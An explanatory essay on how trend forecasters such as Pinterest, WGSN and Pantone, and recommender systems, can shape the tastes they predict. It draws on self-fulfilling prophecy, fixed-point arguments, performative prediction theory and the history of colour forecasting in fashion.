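# How trend forecasts and AI recommenders shape the tastes they predict

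## What trend forecasters and recommender systems do

A trend forecaster predicts which colours, clothes, foods or furnishings people will want in a coming season, and publishes or sells the prediction. A recommender system is software that predicts which items a user will choose or like and uses the predictions to decide what to show, such as the next song on a streaming service or the first row of products in an online shop. Both kinds of prediction can be partly self-fulfilling, because people or software act on them.

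In December 2023 Pinterest, a website where people search for and save pictures of outfits, rooms and recipes, forecast that a look it named "Eclectic Grandpa" would spread in 2024. The look combined retro streetwear, chic cardigans and customised clothes. Pinterest (2023) launched its 2024 forecasts together with an online shop and a five-day pop-up shop in New York where customers could buy products that matched them. According to Pinterest's *2026 marketing playbook*, written for advertisers, Walmart bought the exclusive right to promote Eclectic Grandpa and ran videos and shoppable outfit collections on the site. The playbook also reports that 88% of Pinterest's forecasts over six years came true, judged by searches, saves and clicks on Pinterest itself. Some of that activity may well have come from the shops and the advertising. The case shows how a forecast could cause its own success,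 but not whether this one did, because the playbook gives no growth figure for Eclectic Grandpa.

### What a forecaster sells

Trend forecasting grew up because clothes take a long time to make. The traditional route from first design to shop counter took around 18 months, according to the University of Leeds' *Colour forecasting of the future*, so someone had to choose a colour long before customers could ask for it. In a thesis on colour forecasting, King lists users all along the supply chain, from yarn and fibre makers to fabric mills, garment designers and retailers. Forecasters prepare their colours 18 months to two years ahead of the season. King cites a value of $36bn for the trend forecasting industry. Because yarn makers and retailers may read the same forecast, they can converge on a colour before any shopper has seen it.

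WGSN, a forecasting company with more than 250 analysts and other experts, sells predictions about broad social and economic shifts, consumer behaviour, and particular products. Its advertising emphasises risk, promising that a forecast will help clients avoid costly mistakes and secure "buy-in across teams". For example, an employee who wants to order 50,000 turquoise jumpers can use a forecast to persuade a manager, whether or not turquoise would have sold without the forecast.

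Other forecasters publish their predictions for free. Pantone, which sells colour standards to designers and printers, announces a Color of the Year, and for 2027 it picked a blue-green (Thorsberg, 2026, *Pantone's 2027 Color of the Year Is 'Aqua Splash'*). Pinterest earns money from the advertisers who act on its forecasts. Pinterest (2025) also advises people who make content for the site to build posts around the predicted trends and put the rising search terms in the posts' titles, which gives anyone who searches for those terms more to find.

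People in the field still debate whether all this amounts to prediction. Stephen Westland and Peihua Lai, the colour researchers whose work the University of Leeds article summarises, describe the worry that colour forecasting may work as a sales tool, because people buy more often if the fashionable colour always changes. They also point out that in some cases only three weeks now pass between manufacture and sale. A retailer who can see what sells and restock that fast needs a forecast made two years earlier much less.

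### How a recommender system works

When a listener opens a music app with tens of millions of songs, the service already has a record of what she has played, skipped, saved and searched for, and when. A statistical model uses her record and those of other listeners to score candidate songs, for instance by the probability that she will play each one to the end. Because the catalogue is so large, a quicker, cruder filter usually narrows it to a few hundred candidates before the model scores them. The software ranks the songs by score, perhaps with a rule against three tracks in a row by the same singer, and shows her the highest-ranked ones. It then logs what she does, and the service later retrains the model on the new logs and uses it to make further recommendations.

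A recommender's predictions influence what people choose because they determine what the platform displays most prominently. Suppose a music service's model scores song A at 0.31 and song B at 0.30 for a listener. The gap may be smaller than the model's error, but the screen has only one large slot at the top, so A gets it and she plays A. The service now has evidence that she plays A but none about whether she would have liked B. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes the same effect in video. A model predicts that a visitor will like a clip, so the platform displays it prominently, which makes a click more likely. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of this kind of loop, adds that the next version of the model learns from data that the previous version helped to produce.

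### Predictions that fulfil or defeat themselves

The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in a 1948 essay, using a bank run as his example. A rumour spreads that a sound bank cannot pay its depositors, so they rush to withdraw their money. The bank fails because no bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone on the same day. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as an initially false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. He added that the prophet will then cite the outcome as proof of having been right all along.

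Fybish and Susnjak give a modern version, also from banking. A scoring model rates a loan applicant as likely to default, the bank charges a higher interest rate to cover the risk, and the larger payments cause the borrower to default.

Predictions can also make themselves wrong. In Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's example of a self-negating prediction, a navigation service forecasts light traffic on a route, so drivers switch to it and the road fills up. Some predictions are made in order to prevent what they forecast. Hospitals, for example, use models to flag patients who are likely to return soon after discharge, so that staff can give them extra care that may prevent their return.

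A trend forecast is more likely to start out partly true and become truer once people have read it than to start out false. Pinterest, for example, picks its trends from searches that are already rising. Trend forecasts therefore seldom fit Merton's definition exactly. The wider term "performativity" is useful here because it covers any causal influence of a prediction on the outcome it predicts, whether large or small, and whether towards the prediction or away from it.

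### Choice, belief and preference

Suppose a woman buys vanilla at the same ice-cream shop every Saturday. One week the vanilla has run out, so she buys pistachio. Only her choice has changed, and she will go back to vanilla the next Saturday. Now suppose the shop has vanilla, but a sign names pistachio as the best seller. She orders pistachio because she thinks it must be good if so many customers buy it. The sign has changed her choice by changing her belief about how good the pistachio is, but what she enjoys in an ice cream may be the same as before.

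A preference, or taste, is a lasting disposition to favour some things over others. A customer's taste has shifted towards pistachio ice cream only if she comes to favour it over another flavour when she knows both well, both are available and no sign promotes either. Choices reveal preferences only in part, which makes preferences hard to study, since choices are nearly all that a shop or a website can record. Someone may let a song play to the end because they like it, or because they are busy and can't easily skip it.

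Searches are even weaker evidence. "Normcore", a word for deliberately ordinary clothing, topped Google's list of fashion trends for 2014. Dazed's *Normcore is the most Googled fashion trend of 2014* attributed this to people presumably having no idea what it was. If so, people searched because they were puzzled, and a forecaster who counted their searches as demand would have been mistaken.

Changing what people like does not necessarily wrong them. If the pistachio is good and the sign is honest, the customer who grows to love it has no obvious complaint. Researchers need separate evidence to show that a prediction changed what people chose, that it changed what they like, and that it wronged them.

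### Why a success rate cannot show cause

To say that a forecast caused a trend is to make a claim about the counterfactual, which is what would have happened if the forecaster had said nothing. Nobody observed that, and a forecaster's success rate gives no information about it.

If a forecaster names 25 trends and 22 of them grow, the success rate is 88%. All 22 may have been going to grow anyway, in which case the forecaster is an excellent observer with no influence. But the rate would be the same if only ten had been going to grow and the advertising and press coverage that followed the forecast lifted the other twelve. The forecaster would then be a poor observer with a great deal of influence. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner draw this distinction for predictive models, which can achieve accuracy by learning (fitting people as they are) or by steering (moving people to where they are easier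 to predict).

Pinterest's own evidence does not separate predicting a trend from producing it. Pinterest (2025) cites "Pickle Fix", its forecast that pickle flavours would take off in 2025, as proof of foresight. Searches for "pickle nails" grew by 85%, and clicks through to sellers of pickle seasoning grew by 835%. These figures show growth, but they would look the same if Pinterest's advertisers had caused it. Pinterest says it counts a prediction as having come true if the trend kept growing well into the following year, and a trend can pass that test regardless of why it kept growing.

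Dates and motives sometimes help show whether a forecast anticipated a trend or influenced it. *Pinterest says its trend forecasts are 88% accurate* (Glodek, 2026) examined the forecast that men would start wearing brooches in 2026. Searches for "brooch for men suit" had risen by 90% before Pinterest published anything, which suggests foresight. Brooches then appeared in the autumn and winter 2026 shows of Giorgio Armani, Ralph Lauren and Tory Burch. Pinterest's report from the previous December probably had little to do with this, because fashion houses generally begin a collection months before they show it, and Armani's brooches alluded to the star signs of the late designer and of the niece who succeeded him. Searches for "brooch outfit ideas" on Pinterest are harder to judge. They climbed from June 2026 to a peak in early October, by which time Pinterest had spent ten months urging brands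 and creators to make content about its predicted trends.

The evidence on normcore leans the other way. The Conversation's *Normcore* credits the word to K-Hole, a trend forecaster in New York, and describes Gap's "Dress Normal" campaign of autumn 2014 as following the media excitement about it. But according to Highsnobiety, K-Hole was an art collective whose reports parodied the forecasting industry, and its members told Dazed that everybody had got the idea wrong. They had meant an adaptable personality, able to fit in anywhere, and other people took it to mean plain jeans and white trainers. K-Hole can hardly have foreseen a trend that it did not mean to describe, so the word itself must have had some influence, at least on what magazines wrote and how Gap advertised. Working out how many more people wore plain jeans because of it would require knowing how many would have worn them in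 2014 anyway.

In a cleaner test, the forecaster would list candidate trends, publish a random half, keep the rest secret and compare the two halves a year later. The success rate of the unpublished trends would measure foresight, and the difference between the halves would measure the effect of publication. However, twenty-odd trends a year is a small sample, and the published trends might draw attention away from the unpublished ones, which would exaggerate the effect.

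### One forecast or millions

A trend forecaster issues a single prediction about everybody, at most a few times a year, and it has no effect unless people read it and act on it. A mill owner who dislikes turquoise can ignore a forecast that favors it. A recommender system makes a separate prediction for each pair of user and item, and the same software arranges what the user sees, so no one has to be persuaded. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner treat this as a departure from the older economic theory of forecasting, in which one central forecast about the whole economy influenced events. With a recommender, each prediction influences one person, and the change in the population is the sum of these individual effects.

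Belief therefore matters less than it did at Merton's bank. The depositors had to hear the rumour, but the listener never sees the score of 0.31 that put song A at the top of her screen, so she cannot discount it as she might a magazine's forecast that she distrusts. Although nobody reads a recommender's scores, they are "public" predictions in the sense used in 1954 by the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, who called a prediction public if it could change events and "private" if it could not.

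Forecasters and recommender systems also differ in how much they control the outcome. WGSN does not own the shops that stock its colours, while a streaming service controls both the recommendation model and the interface that displays its results. Pinterest falls between the two because it publishes forecasts and also runs the feed and search results where the forecast trends compete for attention.

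A streaming service controls what its users see on screen, so it can withhold a recommendation from a random group of them and directly estimate what people would play without it. Pantone has no such group for its Color of the Year, because even people who never heard the announcement shop in stores whose purchasing staff did.

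## How publishing a prediction can make it come true

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued that nobody could forecast the economy with economic theory and statistics alone. Unlike a prediction of an eclipse, an economic forecast changes the figures it predicts, because businesses read it and act on it. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, Morgenstern held that this effect invalidated any economic forecast published with enough authority and reach.

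Suppose 20% of shoppers would buy a green garment next autumn if nobody published a forecast. A trend forecaster who works this out and publishes "20%" will be wrong if her forecast leads shops to stock more green and shoppers to try it. She can raise the figure to allow for the extra sales, but publishing the higher figure will increase sales further, so she will have to raise it again. It isn't obvious that she will ever reach a figure that will still be right after she publishes it.

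### A forecast that allows for its own effect

Two papers from 1954 showed that at least one forecast will come true if published, even when people react to it, provided that the outcome has an upper and a lower limit and responds continuously to the forecast. Grunberg and Modigliani studied price forecasts in *The Predictability of Social Events*. Herbert Simon studied elections, where a poll may draw voters towards the leading candidate (a bandwagon effect) or towards the one who is behind (an underdog effect).

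When there is only one number to predict, a short proof shows that some forecast will come true after publication, provided people's response to forecasts is continuous. Let p be the published forecast of the share of shoppers who will buy green, and R(p) the share who do buy it once p is public. Both lie between 0 and 1, so the actual share cannot be lower than a forecast of 0 or higher than a forecast of 1. As the forecast rises from 0 to 1, the actual share therefore starts at or above it and ends at or below it. If R is continuous, so that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the share jump, the intermediate value theorem guarantees that the two are equal for at least one forecast. That forecast, where R(p) = p, comes true after publication. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this result to several linked quantities.

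Suppose that when a forecaster predicts that a share p of shoppers will buy green, the share who do is R(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p. Without a forecast, 20% of shoppers would buy green (assuming for simplicity that publishing 0 has the same effect as publishing nothing), and every ten points on the forecast add six points to sales. The forecast is correct when R(p) = p, which gives p = 0.5. If she publishes 50%, exactly 50% of shoppers will buy green, and her record will look perfect. But only 20% would have bought it if she had published nothing, so her forecast caused the other 30 points.

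She can also reach 0.5 without knowing the formula, by publishing each season's sales share as the next season's forecast. If her first forecast is 0, the share who buy green is 0.2. Publishing 0.2 raises the share to 0.32, and publishing 0.32 raises it to 0.392. The next share is about 0.435, and the gap between the share and 0.5 keeps shrinking by 40% each season. Someone who looked only at the sales records would see green steadily gaining popularity and a forecaster steadily improving.

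The argument also covers forecasts that put people off. Suppose shoppers avoid whatever they expect to be common, so that R(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p. The same routine then gives 0.8, 0.32, 0.608 and 0.435, alternating above and below 0.5 but getting closer each time, and it also ends at 0.5. Morgenstern was right that publishing a forecast can make it wrong, but a different forecast may still come true after it is published.

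Finding a forecast that stays correct once it is published may be much harder than proving that one exists. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, notes that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know every relationship in the market, including how far people will believe her. Publishing last season's sales as the forecast avoids this problem only if shoppers respond in the same way every year and not too strongly. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in an uncertain but otherwise well-behaved economy with many markets, a public forecast that is right on average may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

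### Two outcomes from the same shoppers

A straight-line response allows only one forecast to come true, unless the line is R(p) = p itself. In fashion the response may well be S-shaped. A forecast that green will stay rare persuades hardly anyone, while one that green is about to become common persuades many people. Raising the forecast further has little extra effect because the remaining shoppers dislike green. On one such curve, R(p) = 0.1 + 0.8(3p² − 2p³), the only forecasts that come true are roughly 0.15, exactly 0.5 and roughly 0.85.

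The middle forecast, 0.5, is unstable. If the forecaster publishes 0.49, slightly fewer than 49% of shoppers buy green, and her later forecasts drift down to 0.15. If she publishes 0.51, they drift up to 0.85. Shoppers' tastes are the same in both cases, but either 15% or 85% of them can end up buying green, depending on whether the first forecast was below or above 0.5. Her forecasts end up exactly right either way, so their accuracy doesn't show that the other outcome was possible.

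To study which people make forecasts self-fulfilling or self-defeating, Palacio-Vera divides a population into "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, and "hermits", who do the opposite. Bank depositors during a run are trackers, while drivers choosing between two roads are hermits. If everyone is a tracker and believes the forecaster, whatever she predicts will happen, even though nobody could have made a reliable prediction in private. She can also knowingly mislead people. In one of Palacio-Vera's examples, a forecaster announces that seven-eighths of people will act in a certain way, knowing that the actual figure will be half of what she announces. Her private prediction of seven-sixteenths is correct.

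With enough hermits, the outcome tends to return to a level that depends on people's circumstances, whatever the forecaster announced. If everyone is a hermit, this happens only when people correct just part of their last mistake. If they correct all of it, the outcome keeps swinging. Fashion buyers are probably a mix, since some want to wear what others are wearing and some, like hermits, drop a colour once they see it everywhere.

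### When the correct forecast is the least accurate

So far, a forecaster has counted as right if she gets the overall share right. A recommender system has to make a prediction about each person, which changes what accuracy means. Pick one shopper at random and record 1 if she buys green and 0 if she doesn't. The squared error of the forecast is (1 − p)² if she buys and p² if she doesn't. Weighting these by how often each happens, the expected squared error in the original example is

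R(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − R(p))p² = 0.2 + 0.2p(1 − p).

This expression is largest at p = 0.5, the forecast that comes exactly true, and smallest at 0 and 1. The table splits the error into two parts. The first, R(1 − R), is the uncertainty about a single shopper that would remain even if the forecast matched the share. The second is the square of the difference between the forecast and the share.

| Published forecast | Share who buy green | Uncertainty about one shopper | Squared miss | Expected squared error |
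|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.160 | 0.040 | 0.200 |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.218 | 0.014 | 0.232 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.250 |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.218 | 0.014 | 0.232 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.160 | 0.040 | 0.200 |

If the forecaster publishes 0.5, she has the share right but can predict what any one shopper will buy no better than a coin toss. If she publishes 1, she overstates the share by 20 points, but four in five shoppers now buy green, so she is usually right about the individual. She can reduce her error about individual shoppers by exaggerating in either direction.

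Squared error is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster who cannot affect the outcome gets her best expected score by stating what she believes. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* explains why this fails when the forecast affects the outcome. The forecaster can then improve her score both by being closer to the truth and by making the outcome easier to predict, but the scoring rule accounts for only the first. The commenter suggests that people may be overconfident for the same reason, since confidence sometimes increases the chance of success.

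How much this matters depends on how strongly shoppers respond to the forecast. If R(p) were 0.3 + 0.4p, the forecast that comes true would still be 0.5 and its error would still be 0.25, but the error at either extreme would be 0.30, so the forecaster would do best to be honest. With the contrarian shoppers, for whom R(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p, an extreme forecast would have an error of 0.8.

### The general theory

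*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) founded the branch of machine learning theory named after it. Its framework replaces the single forecast with a model that can make a different prediction for each person. The model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, are written θ. The framework centers on the distribution map D(θ), which gives the distribution of data that people produce once a company has put model θ into use. In the green example, θ is the forecast p, and D(p) is a population in which a share R(p) buys green.

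Write ℓ(z; θ) for the error, or loss, of model θ on one data point z. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk, with each model's risk measured on the data that model produces. It is performatively stable if no other model has a lower average loss on D(θ), the data that this model produces, so all models are compared on the same data.

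In the green example, 0.5 is stable because publishing it leads half the shoppers to buy green, and 0.5 is the best single forecast for that population. The forecasts 0 and 1 are optimal but not stable. If the forecaster publishes 1, 80% of shoppers buy green. An analyst who routinely retrains the forecast on those sales will choose 0.8, which reduces the error on the sales already recorded from 0.20 to 0.16. But publishing 0.8 lowers the share who buy green to 68%, and the error rises to 0.232, which is worse than the 0.20 from publishing 1.

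Optimal models don't always go to extremes. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with a biased coin, which can be adapted to shopping. Suppose that, without any influence, 60% of people who bought green last year and 40% of everyone else would buy it this year. Suppose also that each percentage point between the prediction and 50% moves the actual share a fifth of a point in the same direction. For last year's buyers, the stable prediction is 62.5%, and 62.5% of them then buy. The optimal prediction is about 66.7%, although only 63.3% of them then buy. The optimal model overstates the share by about three points because doing so makes these customers slightly easier to predict.

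*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains why stability is much easier to check than optimality. A company can check that a model is stable using only the data the model already produces, but to check that it is optimal, the company has to know what data every alternative would have produced. If the company understands people's responses well enough to simulate them, it can test any number of rounds of retraining without experimenting on real customers.

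### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues also worked out when retraining converges to a stable model. Their condition uses three quantities. The first, ε, is the sensitivity of the distribution map, which limits how far the data can move when the model changes. The distributions that two models produce can be at most ε times as far apart as the models are. The distance between distributions here is the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to reshape one pile of probability into the other. The second, γ, measures how sharply the loss curves upwards as the model moves away from its best setting. The third, β, measures how strongly a change in the data can alter the slope of the loss.

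Retraining converges to a single stable model whenever ε is less than γ/β. Each round then multiplies the remaining distance to that model by at most εβ/γ. Retraining fits the model to the current data, and deployment then shifts the data, but the condition ensures that each change in the model is smaller than the last. For squared error in the green example, γ and β are both 2, and ε is 0.6, the slope of the response. Since 0.6 is below 1, retraining must converge, and the earlier sequence's distance from 0.5 was multiplied by exactly 0.6 each round. The S-shaped response has a slope of 1.2 at its steepest, so the guarantee doesn't apply, which is consistent with its three stable forecasts.

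Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, showed that retraining can converge reliably to the model with the highest performative risk when ε lies between γ/(2β) and γ/β. In the green example that range is 0.5 to 1, and the response is 0.6. Perdomo and colleagues had proved that stable and optimal models must lie within a certain distance of each other, but this limit is often too loose to help. In the example it is 0.6, which rules nothing out because every possible forecast is within 0.5 of the stable forecast of 0.5. Miller and colleagues recommend estimating how people respond to different models and using that estimate to choose one, instead of relying on retraining.

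Retraining may also never settle on a stable forecast. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, everyone does the predicted thing if the forecast is below one half, and nobody does it otherwise. Retraining makes the forecast alternate between 1 and 0 forever, and no forecast can come true. Abrupt changes like this are common because organisations often act on a cut-off. For example, a school might give extra help to every pupil whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a fixed level.

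*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) showed that a forecaster can be right on average despite the jumps by choosing at random among several forecasts. In the example above, she could toss a coin to decide whether to publish one half or a number just below it. Nobody would do the predicted thing in the first case and everybody would in the second, so the average forecast and the average outcome would both be about one half. More generally, Perdomo proved that an efficient algorithm can learn forecasts that are right on average, even within many subgroups, without knowing beforehand how people will respond. This is a strong answer to Morgenstern, and it removes much of the information problem that Palacio-Vera raised.

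However, Perdomo also showed that such forecasts can be nearly useless. In his own example, the chance of an event is always within one percentage point of the published forecast. A forecaster who stays near one half passes a demanding set of statistical tests, but her squared error is about 0.25 because she can't tell how any individual case will turn out. Publishing 0 or 1 instead would reduce her error to 0.01. This gap is much wider than in the green example because people follow the forecast almost exactly.

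### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's distinction between learning and steering comes from a simple piece of algebra. Let φ be the model now in use and θ a possible replacement. The performative risk of θ equals its loss on the current data plus a correction for the change in the data:

PR(θ) = loss of θ on D(φ) + [loss of θ on D(θ) − loss of θ on D(φ)].

A company learns when it reduces the first term, and it steers when it makes the bracket negative. Suppose the forecaster now publishes 0 and is considering 1. On the old data, where 20% of shoppers buy green, a forecast of 1 has an error of 0.8. On the new data, where 80% buy green, its error is 0.2, so the bracket is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. If she tested the new forecast on past sales, she would reject it, even though it would do well once published.

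In this case steering doesn't improve her accuracy, because the forecast of 0 also had an error of 0.2. A forecaster who cared only about accuracy would have no reason to prefer one extreme to the other, though a retailer with a warehouse full of green jumpers to sell would. If the forecaster started from 0.5, however, moving to either extreme would make her more accurate, cutting her error from 0.25 to 0.2.

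*Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) describes how companies pursue each strategy, learning and steering. A company learns when it trains a model on historical records. To steer, it has to find out what would happen under different models, either by running randomised experiments or by explicitly modelling how people respond. A company can steer users without anyone there intending to. If engineers test several versions on live users and keep the one with the smallest error, they may select a version that succeeded partly by changing what users did.

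Ordinary records are often a poor guide to a prediction's effect. If a system always makes the same prediction for the same kind of customer, an analyst can't easily separate the effect of the prediction from the effect of the customer type. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recommend recording every prediction alongside its outcome, and describe randomly varying the predictions as one way to separate the two effects.

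### How far a firm can steer

Steering is only possible for a firm that can change what people do. Hardt and colleagues call this capacity performative power. Take a group of people, a set of actions open to the firm, and a way to measure the distance between two versions of a person's data. For each action, find the average distance between what people's data look like now and what they would look like if the firm took that action. Performative power is the largest such average:

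P = the maximum over actions f of the average over people u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

Here z(u) is a person's current data and z_f(u) is the counterfactual data under action f. (The formal definition uses a supremum, which covers cases in which the firm can approach a maximum without quite reaching it.)

Suppose we measure each shopper's probability of buying green. A forecaster who now publishes 0.5 can shift that probability by at most 0.3, by publishing 0 or 1, so the forecaster's performative power is 0.3. If she now publishes 0, her power is 0.6, because she could switch to 1. Performative power depends on the firm's current action, the other actions available to it and the behaviour the investigator chooses to measure. An investigator can measure it without knowing the firm's motives or deciding which companies belong to the same market, which is why Hardt and colleagues suggest it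 for competition policy. Researchers have estimated it from the effect of screen position on clicks, as the section on retail and streaming explains.

The advantage of steering vanishes as a firm's performative power, P, approaches zero. Hardt and colleagues proved that a firm that only trains on existing data comes within 4LP of the lowest possible performative risk, where L measures how much the loss can change with the data. They compare a firm with low performative power to a small farmer who has to accept the market price of wheat, and a firm with high performative power to a company that can set its own prices.

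The results about markets come from a more specialised model, in which people alter their data to get a favourable prediction. A video maker, for example, might lengthen her videos because the platform's model favours long ones. Each person knows the firm's prediction rule and changes their data only if the benefit outweighs the effort or expense.

Under these assumptions a monopoly can have considerable power, because people will accept any change that still leaves the service worth using. A good alternative reduces that power. If video makers could do equally well elsewhere without changing their videos, the platform would have no power over them. Personalisation increases a firm's power. With one cut-off for everyone, only people near the cut-off have a reason to change, whereas a firm that can identify each person and set a separate rule for them can get everyone to change as much as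 they are willing to.

Competition can remove performative power completely. In the version with two firms, their services are perfect substitutes, people choose whichever offers them more, and each firm sets a single cut-off and won't run at a loss. When neither firm can do better by changing its cut-off, each has zero performative power. But few real services are perfect substitutes; a listener who leaves a streaming service, for example, may lose ten years of playlists.

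Hardt and colleagues also consider many firms that share influence equally and want to minimise the same loss. As the number of firms grows, their models approach a performatively stable model for the market as a whole. If the firms collude, they have the power of a monopoly and can choose the performatively optimal model. In the green example, many small competing forecasters would end up publishing 0.5, while a cartel could publish 0 or 1. Morgenstern noted in 1928 that a monopoly forecast affects events differently from several competing forecasts. Forecasters who copy one another might also have a large combined effect without agreeing to, although this model doesn't include copying.

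### What the theory leaves out

The basic theory ignores the effects of earlier predictions. As Kehrenberg and colleagues put it, the environment always reacts to a model as if it were the first one deployed. If the forecaster published 1 every year for a decade and then published 0, the share of shoppers who buy green would immediately return to 0.2. This is hard to believe, because after ten years people would own green coats and want matching scarves.

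Researchers have since developed "stateful" versions of the theory, in which the response also depends on what happened before. Suppose underlying demand moves a tenth of the way towards last season's sales. After one season at 80%, demand without a forecast would be 26% instead of 20%. Brown and colleagues proved in 2022, according to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, that retraining can still converge in such a setting under a broader version of the sensitivity condition.

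Shoppers' trust may also change over time. A forecaster who publishes 1 and sees a share of 0.8 has exaggerated, and shoppers may remember it. If their response weakened to R(p) = 0.2 + 0.3p, publishing 1 would produce a share of only 0.5, and her error would be 0.5. Exaggeration that worked for one season could therefore hurt her over several. Góis and colleagues extended the theory in 2024 to cover a loss of trust after inaccurate predictions. Other extensions cover competing firms that retrain at the same time and people who influence one another through social networks.

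The theory also doesn't distinguish between changing people and attracting different people. In their review, Fybish and Susnjak call the first a "concept shift", where the same kind of person behaves differently, and the second a "covariate shift", where the mix of people changes. A magazine feature on green clothes might raise the green share of a shop's sales by bringing in people who already loved green, without changing any customer's mind.

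Performative risk measures prediction error and performative power measures changes in behaviour, so neither measures whether people are better off. Hardt and colleagues describe power as a potential for harm and say it takes further argument to show that consumers are actually harmed. The green forecaster's error is the same whether 20% or 80% of shoppers buy green, even if one of these outcomes leaves people with clothes they never wear.

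Researchers disagree about what a forecaster should do with this influence. According to Fybish and Susnjak, the philosopher Donal Khosrowi distinguishes an "appraisal view", on which the influence of predictions can be good, from a "mitigation view", on which modellers should try to counteract it. Khosrowi finds both unsatisfactory. If modellers pursue good effects, their values may shape the predictions in ways that make them less credible, and if they try to cancel every effect, they may lose real benefits.

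The response curve also can't show whether tastes have changed. Shoppers might follow R(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p because shops replaced their blue stock with green, because people wanted to match their friends, or because seeing more green taught them to like it. Only the last is a preference shift, and the sales figures could be identical in all three cases. Even if demand stayed at 0.26 after the forecasts stopped, the extra six percentage points might come from people who bought green scarves to go with coats they already had.

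## Fashion: how a trend forecast reaches the shops

A colour forecast reaches shoppers only if other people act on it first, usually a committee of colour specialists, the fabric makers at a trade fair, the dyers, and the buyers who order stock for shops. All of them have reasons to follow a forecast whether or not they believe it, but any of them can drop the colour.

### The colour committee

Colour forecasting grew out of the sale of dyes. In the nineteenth century, dye houses in Lyon supplied cards of their shades to companies that repackaged them as reports on Paris trends. According to Cassidy's *Colour Forecasting*, even early twentieth-century forecasts were colour ideas from dye makers' experiments, and the makers had an interest in promoting them. The First World War cut American manufacturers off from French colour news and German dyes. The Textile Color Card Association of America,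 which began work in New York in 1915, issued its first forecast in 1917. It is now the Color Association of the United States, whose panels of five to ten specialists meet twice a year to choose colours about two years ahead.

King (2011), in a doctoral thesis also titled *Colour Forecasting*, describes a similar committee. In November 2008, sixteen members of the British Textile Colour Group met in London to choose colours for the winter of 2010/11. Each spent 10 to 15 minutes presenting at least four boards of pictures and colour swatches. They cited influences including the economic crisis, a trip to Japan and British obesity statistics. The members grouped similar boards, and each placed five stickers on the ones they thought most influential. The next day, two members turned the winning boards into five palettes, which the rest approved. The group then sent its colours to Intercolor,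 an international body whose 13 member countries followed much the same process and took home a shared colour card 24 months before the season.

The people in the room included staff from Marks & Spencer, Liberty and the forecasting company Peclers, so some of those predicting the colours worked for companies that would soon order them. If a retailer's designer votes for a muted green and then puts it in the shops, the forecast partly described her own plans.

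King also noticed that less experienced members usually deferred to more experienced ones, so the members may have agreed less than the final palette suggested. Intercolor's final palette could differ a good deal from the one the British group had sent, and mills and shops were free to ignore both.

### Fabric makers who announce the fashion

Première Vision is a fabric fair that takes place in Paris every February and September. Mary Lisa Gavenas, who traced its history, calls it the greatest single arbiter of colour trends for fashion. It started in 1973 with 15 weavers, and according to FHCM, the French couture federation, it now has more than 1,300 exhibitors each season. The fair's Italian correspondent, who spent nearly 15 years gathering information from Italian companies for its international trend workshop, told FHCM that trends are "not something you simply make up". But Première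 Vision's *Trends* page lists both analysing what is emerging and guiding colour choices as tasks of its fashion team.

For *Representing Markets*, Rinallo and Golfetto (2006) did an ethnography of the fair, studying people closely in their own setting. They found that the exhibitors acted together to promote their new fabrics as innovations and themselves as trendsetters. In an earlier version of the paper, Rinallo, Golfetto and Gibbert (2005) wrote more bluntly that the fabric companies declare their own innovations to be "the fashion" of the moment. Rinallo and Golfetto call such exhibitors "self-interested theorists" because they benefit from their own theories about the market. A weaver who has just invested in brushed wool, for instance, gains if buyers come to believe it is next winter's fabric.

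The exhibitors compete with one another, but they also settle on common trends through discussions known as "concertation". *Consocia et impera* (Rinallo, Golfetto and Gibbert, 2006) argues that concertation divides French and Italian fabric makers into leaders and followers, which affects their status and their ability to charge premium prices. Consultancies also help make trends. *Creation of Fashion Trends and Role of the Bureau de Style* (Guercini and Ranfagni, 2012) treats style bureaus as producers of trends that help textile firms develop new fabrics.

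Researchers disagree about whether forecasters make similar predictions on purpose. Brannon, a writer on fashion forecasting whom King quotes, denies that there is a conspiracy and argues that forecasters agree because they visit the same fabric fairs and boutiques and belong to the same associations. Rinallo and Golfetto, as King reads them, think the agreement is intentional. King compared three forecasters' palettes for the winter of 2006/07 and judged that more than 70% of Peclers' colours were shared, as one would expect under either explanation. In both cases, a buyer who finds the same green in five trend books should not treat them as five independent predictions, because all five may reflect one opinion.

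### Why mills and buyers follow

A typical trend book has four or five themes with about eight colours each, illustrated with photographs and fabric swatches. Some forecasters also supply designs. According to the design podcast 99% Invisible, a subscription to WGSN cost tens of thousands of dollars and came with 71,000 design templates. A designer could download a shirt, add a pocket, pick a colour that WGSN expected to be popular in two years, and have a finished design. WGSN's founder, who had sold the company and started a rival, complained that shops all looked the same because brands were using the same templates.

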